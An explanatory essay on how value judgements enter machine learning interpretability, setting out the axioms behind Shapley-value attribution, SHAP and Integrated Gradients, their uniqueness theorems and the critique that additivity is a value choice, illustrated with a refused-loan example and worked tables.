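# Values in machine learning interpretability: how formal ideals such as additivity shape what counts as an explanation

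## What it means to call interpretability value-laden

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs. A model is a function, learned from data, that turns inputs into an output such as a score or a class. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that few people understand, and researchers have developed many methods for explaining them over the past decade. These methods often start from a formal ideal, a mathematical property that an explanation must have, which the designer fixes before asking what the explanation's readers need. The most common is additivity, which requires that an output be divided into one share per input, with the shares adding up to the output. Critics call the choice of such an ideal value-laden, meaning that it depends on a judgement about what matters, which evidence and logic alone do not settle.

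### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and refuses everyone below 60. Its model uses four facts about the applicant, called features: the number of late payments, the debt ratio, the average age of the accounts and the number of accounts in good standing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists all four among the inputs used by the American credit-scoring company FICO. FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and gave interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

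A bank's model gives an applicant a score of 45, and the applicant asks why. The bank can choose among several explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an account of the model's behaviour for people to read. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. If the average applicant scores 65, it might account for the 20-point difference by subtracting 15 points for late payments, 10 for the debt ratio and 2 for the age of the accounts, and adding 7 for the accounts in good standing. A counterfactual explanation instead names a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as two fewer late payments.

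Both accounts can be true of the same model. An applicant can't tell from the attribution what to do next, and the counterfactual doesn't show an auditor how much the debt ratio counted. Someone at the bank has to choose between them, and how the model works doesn't determine which to choose.

### A concept without an agreed definition

The field has no shared definition of interpretability. Interpretability is what social scientists call a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must define in workable terms before they can measure it. Creditworthiness is another example. A bank cannot observe it, so it uses whether earlier borrowers repaid within a certain period as a substitute. Each interpretability study or tool must also choose something measurable to represent interpretability.

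Lipton argued in 2016 that interpretability covers several distinct ideas. People wanted it in order to trust a model, find causes, judge whether the model would work in new conditions, inform a human decision-maker, or check for fairness. They also disagreed about which models had it. One definition requires that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and another requires that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. Lipton doubted that linear models, which weight and add their inputs as FICO's do, always meet both definitions, despite their reputation for doing so. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to understand than a small neural network. The weights can also mislead. Flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has features for old age or a weak immune system. In *The Doctor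 Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complained that papers claim interpretability "often axiomatically, without defining it", and added that deciding which definitions are important is a normative question.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition depends on what counts as "understandable", and they conceded that much existing work relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Their more lasting contribution was to sort tests of interpretability into three kinds. The first tests whether an explanation helps real users at their real task, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. A cheaper test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The cheapest involves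 no people and checks a formal property, such as whether the explanation uses few features. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the property.

Additivity is a formal property of this kind, so their condition applies to it. Both early accounts trace the demand for interpretability to goals that nobody has managed to formalise. A bank, for example, cannot list every way in which a credit model might discriminate, so it asks for explanations and hopes that a person will notice any discrimination. Defining a good explanation by a formal property relies on formalisation again, even though the goal itself could not be formalised. That may still work, but somebody has to show that explanations with the property serve the goal.

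The definitions have not converged since. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, because the team checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but errors of that size would not close the gap between 77% and 11%. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

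The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who between them used 16 feature-attribution techniques. Among respondents, 53% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Some of the variety in techniques may also reflect different tasks.

Different groups use even the basic terms differently. Klumbytė and Draude (2025), in *Matters of Explanation*, point out that Preece and colleagues locate interpretability in the person who deciphers a model, whereas Kaur and colleagues locate it in the model's capacity to present its logic. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 interviewees took "interpretability" to mean understanding the model's internals, regardless of any particular output, which would exclude the refused loan applicant's question. *Interpreting "Interpretability"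 and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves "explainability" for connecting what researchers learn from a model to existing scientific knowledge, which is a sensible goal in physics but of little use to a loan applicant. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, attributes such differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines.

"Completeness" shows how a stand-in can be given the name of the thing it stands for. In the attribution literature, it names the axiom that the shares sum to the difference between the output and a reference output, as the applicant's four numbers sum to minus 20. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the word more broadly, for whether an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. Their example is a heat map that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, and contributes nothing to the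 diagnosis or to the decision about what to do next. An explanation can satisfy the axiom and still be incomplete in this broader sense.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that people can pursue the goals behind interpretability, such as detecting bias, without using the word. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think this argument is hasty, because understanding may be useful for almost any goal, much as money is. By contrast, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) keeps the concept, treats its formal conditions as an open question, and looks for a way to deduce them from first principles.

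### How values enter research

Philosophers of science have argued about choices like these since the late 1940s, but Douglas (2016) notes in *Values in Science* that they never contested the influence of values on which questions researchers study. For example, a laboratory that studies explanations for loan officers and leaves applicants for later has put the officers' needs first.

It is less obvious how values enter the choice of concepts. Researchers can test only the theories they have thought of, and only against the background assumptions they hold. Douglas recounts how feminist scholars, from the 1980s on, found that sexist assumptions had led researchers to overlook other explanations in well-conducted studies in primatology and reproductive biology. Proxy measures of interpretability carry a similar risk. A researcher who scores explanations by how few features they mention will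 not learn from that score whether an applicant could act on them.

Values also bear on how much error to accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner held that scientists cannot avoid this judgement by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others, because to report a probability is to accept the hypothesis that this is the probability.

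Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to the work that precedes it. In a 1978 study, which she discusses again in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-read the same slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Reading a doubtful slide as healthy could make dioxin look safer than it is, while reading it as cancerous could lead to needless regulation. Researchers therefore have to choose which error to risk before there are any results for a policy-maker to weigh.

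The bank faces a small version of this. If its letters to applicants list every feature with any influence, people will spend effort on things that hardly matter. If the letters list only the largest influences, people who would object to a small but steady effect that points to discrimination may never learn of it. Often nobody deliberates about such cut-offs. Douglas observes that scientists usually take their threshold for statistical significance from their field's tradition or a software package. The practitioners who took whichever attribution method was easiest to install were doing something similar.

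### The value-free ideal and its critics

The value-free ideal, which Rudner and Douglas attack, allows moral and political values to decide which projects to fund, which experiments are permissible and what to do with the results. It excludes them only from the inference from evidence to conclusion, for the good reason that wanting a result to be true is no evidence that it is. Defenders such as Isaac Levi held that shared standards of inference were enough to guide scientists across the gap between evidence and theory. Ernan McMullin added that weighing practical consequences is a job for those who apply a theory.

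Douglas accepts the core of this. She writes that evidence and values are different things, and that no value judgement can support a factual claim. In her account, values play an indirect role by settling how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of an error. She disagrees with McMullin because users cannot weigh risks they never see, and because people act on what scientists tell them. There are positions between these two. Elliott (2025), in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, describes realising that one can reject one formulation of the ideal while holding on to others.

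For interpretability, the ideal suggests an attractive division of labour. The mathematician proves that a method has a certain property, and the bank decides whether it wants an explanation with that property. The proof is free of moral values because it holds whatever anyone wants. Whether the division works in practice depends on whether the bank and the applicant can see that there is a choice to make.

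The ideal also needs a clear line between the values it permits and those it excludes. It permits epistemic values, which are qualities that are supposed to mark a theory as true or at least as good science. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Non-epistemic values are moral, social and political, such as fairness or public health. Kuhn thought that scientists who share his five criteria can still disagree, because the criteria are imprecise and conflict with one another. For example, whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depends on the task. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its motion, where Ptolemy needed two, but predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much calculation in either system. Lipton found the same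 ambiguity in decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree may be enormous while the path that any one case takes through it is short.

Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, doubted that cognitive and non-cognitive values can be sharply separated. She contrasted simplicity, in the sense of positing few kinds of thing, with a value she found in feminist research, giving equal standing to different kinds of thing. Economic models that treat a household as a single actor are simple because they assume that everyone in it has the same interests as its head. This hides the other members' interests and lends support to policies built on the same assumption. If a rival model that represents the members separately fits the data equally well, simplicity can count against it only if we have grounds for believing that the world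 is simple. Without such grounds, Longino argued, a preference for the simpler model serves a political function even though it looks purely scientific.

Her argument is narrower than some readers suggest. She denied that the traditional values are always politically regressive, and said that there may be good reasons to rely on them in a given context. Her argument also needs adapting to explanations, where simplicity has a justification she did not consider, which is that people can hold only so much in their heads. That justification concerns readers and has nothing to do with truth. It makes simplicity even harder to classify as an epistemic value, because the right amount depends on who is reading and for what purpose.

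### Three claims in one phrase

"Value-laden" can mean different things. In *On "Value-Laden" Science*, Ward (2021) distinguishes four relations between values and choices. Values can motivate a choice, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it. Her later chapter *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* (2025) takes up the objection that scientists could always avoid value-laden choices by tossing a coin. A bank that tossed a coin to choose between attributions and counterfactuals would have no motive for preferring either, but the choice would still affect its applicants.

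For disputes about formal ideals, a coarser division into three claims is enough. The weakest is that someone made a choice that evidence and logic left open. In the loan example, the attributions compared the applicant with the average applicant. Comparing her with the average successful applicant instead would have changed the numbers. Identifying such an alternative is enough to establish a claim of this kind.

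A stronger claim is that the choice favours some purposes or people over others. Perhaps a list of shares suits the bank's engineers, who want to check the model, better than it suits the applicant. This is partly an empirical question, so settling it requires studying what people do with the explanations they get, not only showing that an alternative existed.

The strongest claim is that the choice is wrong, and supporting it requires a standard as well as evidence. Rudner's drug tester is right to make a value judgement and would be at fault for refusing to think about it. Much of the hostility in this debate comes from confusing the claims. A critic may show that there was a choice and write as though this proved the choice wrong, or a defender may take the critic to be saying that the choice was wrong and reply that the theorem is correct.

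### Four positions

Some researchers start from axioms, stating mathematically what any acceptable explanation must satisfy and then deriving a method from those requirements. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, was derived this way in 2017. Leif Hancox-Li and I. Elizabeth Kumar, writing in 2021, want to expose the values in those axioms, because they believe that additivity was adopted for mathematical convenience and excludes other sources of meaning. A third position, rooted in research on human-computer interaction, holds that an explanation becomes meaningful only when somebody uses it, whatever its properties. Others accept that every explanation leaves things out and would judge each simplification by whether it serves its purpose.

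## The case for starting from axioms

The case for starting from axioms begins with the lack of an agreed definition of interpretability. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that without one, explanations depend on the method someone happens to choose. Most of the axioms in use come from game theory, where they addressed how people should divide money they had earned together.

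### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied this question for cooperative games, in which any subset of the players can form a coalition. A function v gives the amount that each coalition could earn by itself, and the empty coalition earns nothing. A fair division is hard to find because what a player adds may depend on who has already joined. Under Shapley's rule, the players join one at a time, and we record how much each adds on arrival. A player's share, now known as the Shapley value, is the average of these additions over every possible order of joining.

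For player i in a game with n players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the amount i adds by joining S.

To apply this to a model, we treat the features as the players. Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 2 penalty points for a recent late payment, 4 for a high debt ratio, and 2 more for having both. If a and b equal 1 when the problem is present and 0 when it is absent, the penalty is 2a + 4b + 2ab. An applicant with both problems gets 8 points. The baseline, or reference input, is an applicant with neither problem, who gets 0 points. The coalition values are 0 for no features, 2 for the late payment alone, 4 for the debt ratio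 alone, and 8 for both.

Two of the 8 points are an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. They belong to neither feature in particular, and the two possible orders assign them differently:

| Order of joining | Late payment adds | Debt ratio adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 2 | 6 |
| Debt ratio first | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 5 |

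Whichever feature is added second gets credit for the whole interaction. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each gets 1 of the 2 interaction points on top of its separate effect. The split is equal even though the debt ratio's separate effect is twice as large as the other feature's.

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements. Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the shares to add up to what all the players earn together. Symmetry requires equal shares for any two players who would each add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither. The dummy axiom requires that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

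The fourth axiom, linearity, relates players' shares across different games. If one game's earnings are the sum of the earnings in two others, each player's share in that game must be the sum of that player's shares in the other two. Linearity extends Shapley's own version, which covered plain sums, to weighted sums.

These axioms lead to 3 and 5 without any averaging. The penalty is the sum of three smaller games, 2a, 4b and 2ab. In 2a, the debt ratio is a dummy, so the late payment gets both points. In 4b, the late payment is the dummy, so the debt ratio gets all 4. In 2ab, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give them 1 point each. By linearity, the late payment gets 2 + 1 = 3 points in total and the debt ratio gets 4 + 1 = 5. Shapley's general proof breaks every game into pieces of this kind.

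The derivation needs all four axioms. If we give up any one of them, other rules become possible, and they produce different explanations of the same 8 points:

| Rule | Late payment | Debt ratio | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 5 | none |
| Remove each feature in turn from the full set and record the drop | 4 | 6 | completeness |
| Add the features in a fixed order, late payment first | 2 | 6 | symmetry |
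| Divide the total equally | 4 | 4 | dummy |
| Split the interaction in proportion to the separate effects | 2.67 | 5.33 | linearity |

A loan officer might well think the last row is fairer than the first. Linearity excludes the last row because the way it splits the 2ab term depends on the 2a and 4b terms, which would be the same with or without the interaction.

The literature uses "additivity" for both completeness and linearity, which causes confusion. Writers on explanation usually mean completeness, and game theorists usually mean linearity. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a later paper by the developers of SHAP, describes completeness as "known as additivity in game theory", while Biccari and colleagues use the word for linearity. The two axioms are independent. Removing each feature in turn satisfies linearity but not completeness, because its shares sum to 10 rather than 8. The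 proportional split sums to 8, so it satisfies completeness, but it breaks linearity. A critic who dislikes shares that sum to a total is therefore objecting to completeness, while one who accepts the shares but dislikes the equal division of interactions is objecting to linearity.

### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing attribution methods produce explanations of the same form. They treated an explanation as a model in its own right, a simpler one that approximates the original. In all six methods this simpler model is a constant plus one number for each feature that is present:

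g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent. One of the six was LIME, which fits a linear model to the original's behaviour near a single input. Another, DeepLIFT, passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network. The methods disagreed about which numbers to put in.

Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that attributions should have. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness requires that any feature absent from the input receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's attribution must not fall. They concluded that only the Shapley value has all three properties, and named their approach SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

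A player can be left out of a game, but a credit model usually cannot run without a debt ratio. The axioms don't determine what it means for a feature to be absent, and different definitions can lead to different attributions. SHAP defines the value of a coalition of features as the model's expected output when only those features are known. With no features known, this is the average output, so the attributions account for the difference between the average and the output for this applicant. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. Much of the paper therefore concerns approximations, some of which assume that the features are independent. Kernel SHAP, the best known, obtains the Shapley values from a weighted linear regression.

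Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reached similar axioms by way of gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and developers often use it to judge which inputs matter. This method fails when the output levels off. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero. A gradient method therefore gives the input no credit, even though moving it from a baseline of 0 to 2 raised the output. Their sensitivity axiom excludes such results by requiring that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. They also required that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, however differently they are built, a requirement that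 DeepLIFT violates.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradients along the way. The attribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where F is the model and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the penalty example, a and b both equal t at each point on the line. The gradient is 2 + 2t for the late payment and 4 + 2t for the debt ratio, and these average 3 and 5. Here the method agrees with the Shapley value. Completeness also holds in general, because adding up a function's gradients along a path gives the total change in the function.

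Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it limits the output all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because neither can raise the output while the other is at 0. Although their paper argues for using axioms to settle such questions, Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

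### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from the claim that only one method satisfies the axioms. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity. In 1985 H. Peyton Young replaced the last two with strong monotonicity, the game-theoretic counterpart of consistency, and showed that the Shapley value is again the only solution. Lundberg and Lee built on Young's theorem, which still requires symmetry, but argued that symmetry was redundant for models because consistency already implied it.

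Van Batenburg (2025) showed in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, that Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not imply symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features receive equal shares. The counterexample is a method that adds features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds. Take two interchangeable features, each worth 1 alone and together worth 3. The method gives 1 to the feature that joins first and 2 to the other. The shares sum to 3, and we can set the shares of absent features to zero. Consistency also holds, because each share is one of the feature's contributions and cannot fall when all of those contributions rise. The method therefore has all three properties but treats identical features differently. Without symmetry, there is at least one such method for every ordering of the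 features.

Van Batenburg found two further faults. The formula as Lundberg and Lee printed it can give the wrong total when some features are absent. In one example the attributions sum to 1 where the output is 2. Their symmetry property, as stated, also contradicts the other properties if it applies to absent features as well as present ones. When an absent feature is interchangeable with a present one, missingness gives the absent feature zero, symmetry then gives the present one zero too, and the attributions no longer add up to the output.

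The corrected theorem is that the Shapley value is the only explanation that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry among the features that are present, and consistency judged on those features alone. The correction does little to weaken the defenders' case, since most people would accept symmetry if asked. But symmetry is a substantive condition, because someone who knows that one feature causes another may want to credit the cause first, and symmetry rules that out. *Explainable AI for Trees* repeats the faulty version, presenting the same three properties as sufficient.

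Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Any route from the baseline to the input defines an attribution method, and the straight line is the only single route that always treats symmetric features alike. But averages over several routes can satisfy the same axioms. The Shapley value, for example, is the average over the routes that switch on one feature at a time.

Both theorems pick out one explanation from many. Tan, Hooker and colleagues point out in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) that when a model contains interactions, no single additive explanation characterises it perfectly, and that methods differ in how they distribute the interactions. This is compatible with the theorems, because the axioms determine a division that the model leaves open.

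### Reasons for the approach

Sundararajan and colleagues adopted axioms because they had failed to find a satisfactory test of explanations. When an explanation looks wrong, either the method has misdescribed the model or the model has learned something odd. In one of their pictures, the explanation for the label "cabbage butterfly" highlights parts of a leaf as well as the insect. That may be an error, or the network may have used the leaf as a clue. A common test deletes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. But deletion produces unnatural pictures, and the score may drop only because the network has never seen anything like them. The researchers reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a flawed method from an odd model or from the effects of altering the picture.

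A theorem avoids the problem because it holds for every model, good or bad. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) criticizes starting from axioms but accepts this as an understandable reason for doing so. The theorem guarantees only the property it states, not that the property is useful to a reader.

Uniqueness also limits arbitrary choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features identically. With that much disagreement, a bank could try several methods and send applicants the least embarrassing explanation. Committing beforehand to a baseline and a set of axioms that only one method satisfies would prevent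 this.

Sarpong and Commey defend axioms more modestly than Lundberg and Lee did. They think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and that stating the axioms turns an unresolvable empirical dispute into a modelling decision. They also hold that every attribution method makes assumptions. This position is easier to defend, but it concedes much of the critics' case because it treats the axioms as a choice.

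When axioms are stated, people can work out their consequences and then accept or reject them. For example, some medical models predict several quantities at once, such as the ages of different organs. Researchers had usually computed a separate SHAP explanation for each quantity, but it was unclear whether they had to. Biccari and colleagues recently proved that Shapley's axioms, extended to several outputs, allow only these separate explanations. Anyone who wants an explanation that links the outputs must therefore give up at least one axiom. That conflict would have been much harder to find in a method built on intuition alone.

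The remaining reason is that shares that sum to a total are easy to read and audit. An applicant with 8 penalty points who learns that 3 come from the late payment and 5 from the debt ratio can check the addition, and an auditor can confirm that the bank has accounted for every point. If the figures were 4 and 6, which sum to 10, neither could easily tell what a point stood for. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues more generally that completeness gives a meaning to the size and sign of each attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds a practical reason for linearity, which applies to ensembles, systems that combine the votes of several models. Linearity guarantees that an explanation of the ensemble is the weighted sum of the explanations of its members.

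Sundararajan and colleagues attached a condition to their argument for completeness that later users often omit. They thought completeness was clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, as when an insurer sets premiums from credit data, and contrasted this with models whose score is used only to pick the top label. A bank that refuses everyone on the wrong side of a threshold falls somewhere between the two, because it calculates a number but the applicant gets a yes or a no.

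Lundberg and Lee tested whether their attributions matched human intuition, using participants from an online labour market. In one task, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, but only 2 if the patient had both. In the other, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where only the best result counted. The Shapley values for the second task are $3, $2 and nothing. In both tasks the participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is some evidence that people find the Shapley division natural, but it doesn't show that they want a division, because the experimenters had asked them to assign credit among the inputs. Tan and colleagues found that machine learning practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of other kinds, even though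 explanations that represented interactions tended to be more accurate.

### Doubts from game theory

Some game theorists had reservations about these axioms long before anyone applied them to models. Hancox-Li and Kumar report that Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called some of them "mathematically convenient" in 1994, and that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called some "not so innocent" in 1957. Hancox-Li and Kumar do not specify which axioms either pair meant. Linearity is the axiom game theorists most often consider debatable. When two games are combined, the players may bargain differently than they would in each game separately, so it is unclear why their shares should add up.

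A defender of additivity can answer that the worry about bargaining has less force for models, because features do not bargain. If a bank averages the scores of two models, it seems reasonable to explain the combined score by averaging the explanations of the two models.

The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming linearity. Young did so using monotonicity, and Roger Myerson did so in 1980 by requiring that, for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other left. In the penalty example, the late payment's share falls from 3 to 2 without the debt ratio, and the debt ratio's share falls from 5 to 4 without the late payment, so each loses 1. People who find linearity artificial may find this a natural way to think about a joint effect. When several quite different sets of requirements lead to the same rule, it is harder to dismiss the rule as a by-product of one convenient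 assumption.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, which are the smaller games that some of its players could play among themselves. An analyst can therefore derive the Shapley value for a credit model without deciding how to explain unrelated models.

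These are good answers to doubts about linearity, but Young, Myerson and Neyman all follow Shapley in keeping completeness, the requirement that the shares sum to the output. They strengthen the case that the Shapley value is a good way to divide an output into such shares. They don't settle whether an output must be divided this way, which is the question that most concerns Hancox-Li and Kumar.

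### The demand for formal correctness

Other researchers think that the existing axioms are too weak and that the remedy is more formal definition. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe axioms such as sensitivity as "meaningful sanity checks" that do not define what makes an explanation correct. They observe that many methods began as an algorithm with no stated problem to solve, so whatever the algorithm produced became the definition of importance.

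Their main evidence concerns suppressors, features that carry no information about the target on their own but still improve the prediction. Suppose a disease unrelated to age raises blood pressure, which also rises with age. A good model will subtract the effect of age from the reading. Take a patient whose blood pressure is 4 units above average, 3 because of age and 1 because of the disease. The model calculates 4 − 3 = 1. With the average patient as the baseline, both Integrated Gradients and the common form of SHAP that treats features as independent attribute +4 to blood pressure and −3 to age. The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the other axioms hold too. But a doctor who sees −3 next to age may wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease.

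Haufe and colleagues propose, as a formal condition, that a feature should receive a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. They report that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all violate this condition, though the result for Shapley values may depend on how one defines the value of a coalition.

A defender of SHAP can reply that −3 is the correct attribution if the question is how the model works, since the model does subtract a term for age. Haufe and colleagues do not deny that the model contains such a term, but they argue that people mostly want explanations for purposes that also require knowledge of the data. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex needs to know whether the model exploits that information or uses it to remove a bias from another feature, and the attribution looks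 the same in both cases. Their argument seems right for the uses they list, which include detecting discrimination, making scientific discoveries and choosing treatments. It is weaker for a developer who only wants to know which inputs the model could do without.

Haufe and colleagues would also reverse the usual order of work. Researchers should first find out what information the users of a particular system need, then state that need as a formal problem, and then design a method and test it, partly on artificial data for which they know the right answer. Since needs differ, Haufe and colleagues expect many notions of correctness. They oppose relying on human judgement alone, because an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has found a previously unknown pattern. But they concede that no formal proof can show that a formal definition captures what people wanted, and they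 look to discussion among several disciplines and professions to assess whether it does.

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, is more confident that there is a single standard. Karimi argues that the disputes persist because researchers have overlooked a ground truth that exists but is hard to obtain, the causal model of the system in question. Others define explanation partly by its audience. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model counts as explainable if the representation is accurate, the audience can understand the language and the explanation meets its purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires information that is provably correct and measurably helps a representative of the target group to understand.

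These definitions are formal, but they leave the audience and purpose unspecified, which can't be derived mathematically. To apply the definitions to the refused loan, someone would have to decide whether the explanation is for the applicant or the auditor, and then find out whether that person understood it. Checking completeness doesn't require knowing who the reader is.

Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise want precise definitions, and they cite the counterfactual explanation as a good example because its objective is clear. But their checklist for new papers lists "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a common pitfall. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they want experiments to validate a formal property separately for each task before anyone relies on it.

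## The case that additivity is a value choice

In a paper published at a 2021 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Hancox-Li and Kumar object mainly to completeness, the requirement that the shares add up to the output. They do not dispute the theorems behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but researchers choose this requirement before the theorems apply. Papers often call it "desirable" without saying who wants it, for what purpose or for what kind of data. They discuss linearity in a footnote, which traces its intuitive appeal to linear regression.

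### The argument

The core of the argument is short. As a list of premises, it runs:

1. Additive attributions suit linear models whose features are independent of one another.
2. Real features are often correlated, and complex models learn interactions between them.
3. A researcher who requires additivity anyway puts tractability ahead of representing that complexity.
4. This preference is a value, because the researcher could have built tools that handle the complexity directly.
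5. Proofs of uniqueness make the choice look objective, which hides it.
6. Starting from what is formally tractable forecloses other sources of meaning, so that people never come to consider them.

The first premise follows from algebra. In a linear model, each feature has a weight βᵢ, and moving that feature from its baseline value xᵢ′ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), whatever the values of the other features. SHAP gives the feature exactly this number when the baseline is the average of the data. The number is therefore both the feature's share of the total change in output and how much the output would drop if that feature alone went back to its baseline.

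When features interact, a feature's share of the score can differ from the effect of removing it. In the earlier penalty example, 2a + 4b + 2ab, the late payment's share of the 8 points was 3, but removing the late payment would reduce the penalty by 4. Features can also be correlated. Someone who pays off an overdue debt usually changes several features of a credit file at once, so the effect of changing one alone may describe something that hardly ever happens.

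Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that imposing a mathematical ideal such as additivity may be appropriate for some purposes, but they think it less appropriate for someone who wants to understand complex interactions without oversimplifying them. They also recognise that additivity is partly a cognitive ideal, since people find sums easy to follow. But they argue that if the features do not behave like the terms of a sum, the explanation only appears understandable. They cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which such explanations gave data scientists unjustified confidence in their models. Even if readers can only take in a simple explanation, that does not mean a researcher should choose the simplification by writing axioms. One could first study what people in a particular setting need, then design the method.

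### Three models with the same explanation

Hancox-Li and Kumar work through only the linear case, where additivity causes no trouble. To compare this with nonlinear cases, suppose three banks each calculate a refusal score between 0 and 1 from two yes-or-no facts, a recent late payment (x₁) and a high debt ratio (x₂). The first bank's score is 1 only if the applicant has both problems (logical AND). The second bank's score is 1 if the applicant has at least one (logical OR). The third bank averages x₁ and x₂. The applicant has both problems, and the baseline is someone with neither.

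| Model | Formula | Share of late payment | Share of debt ratio | Fall in score if one problem goes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Average | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

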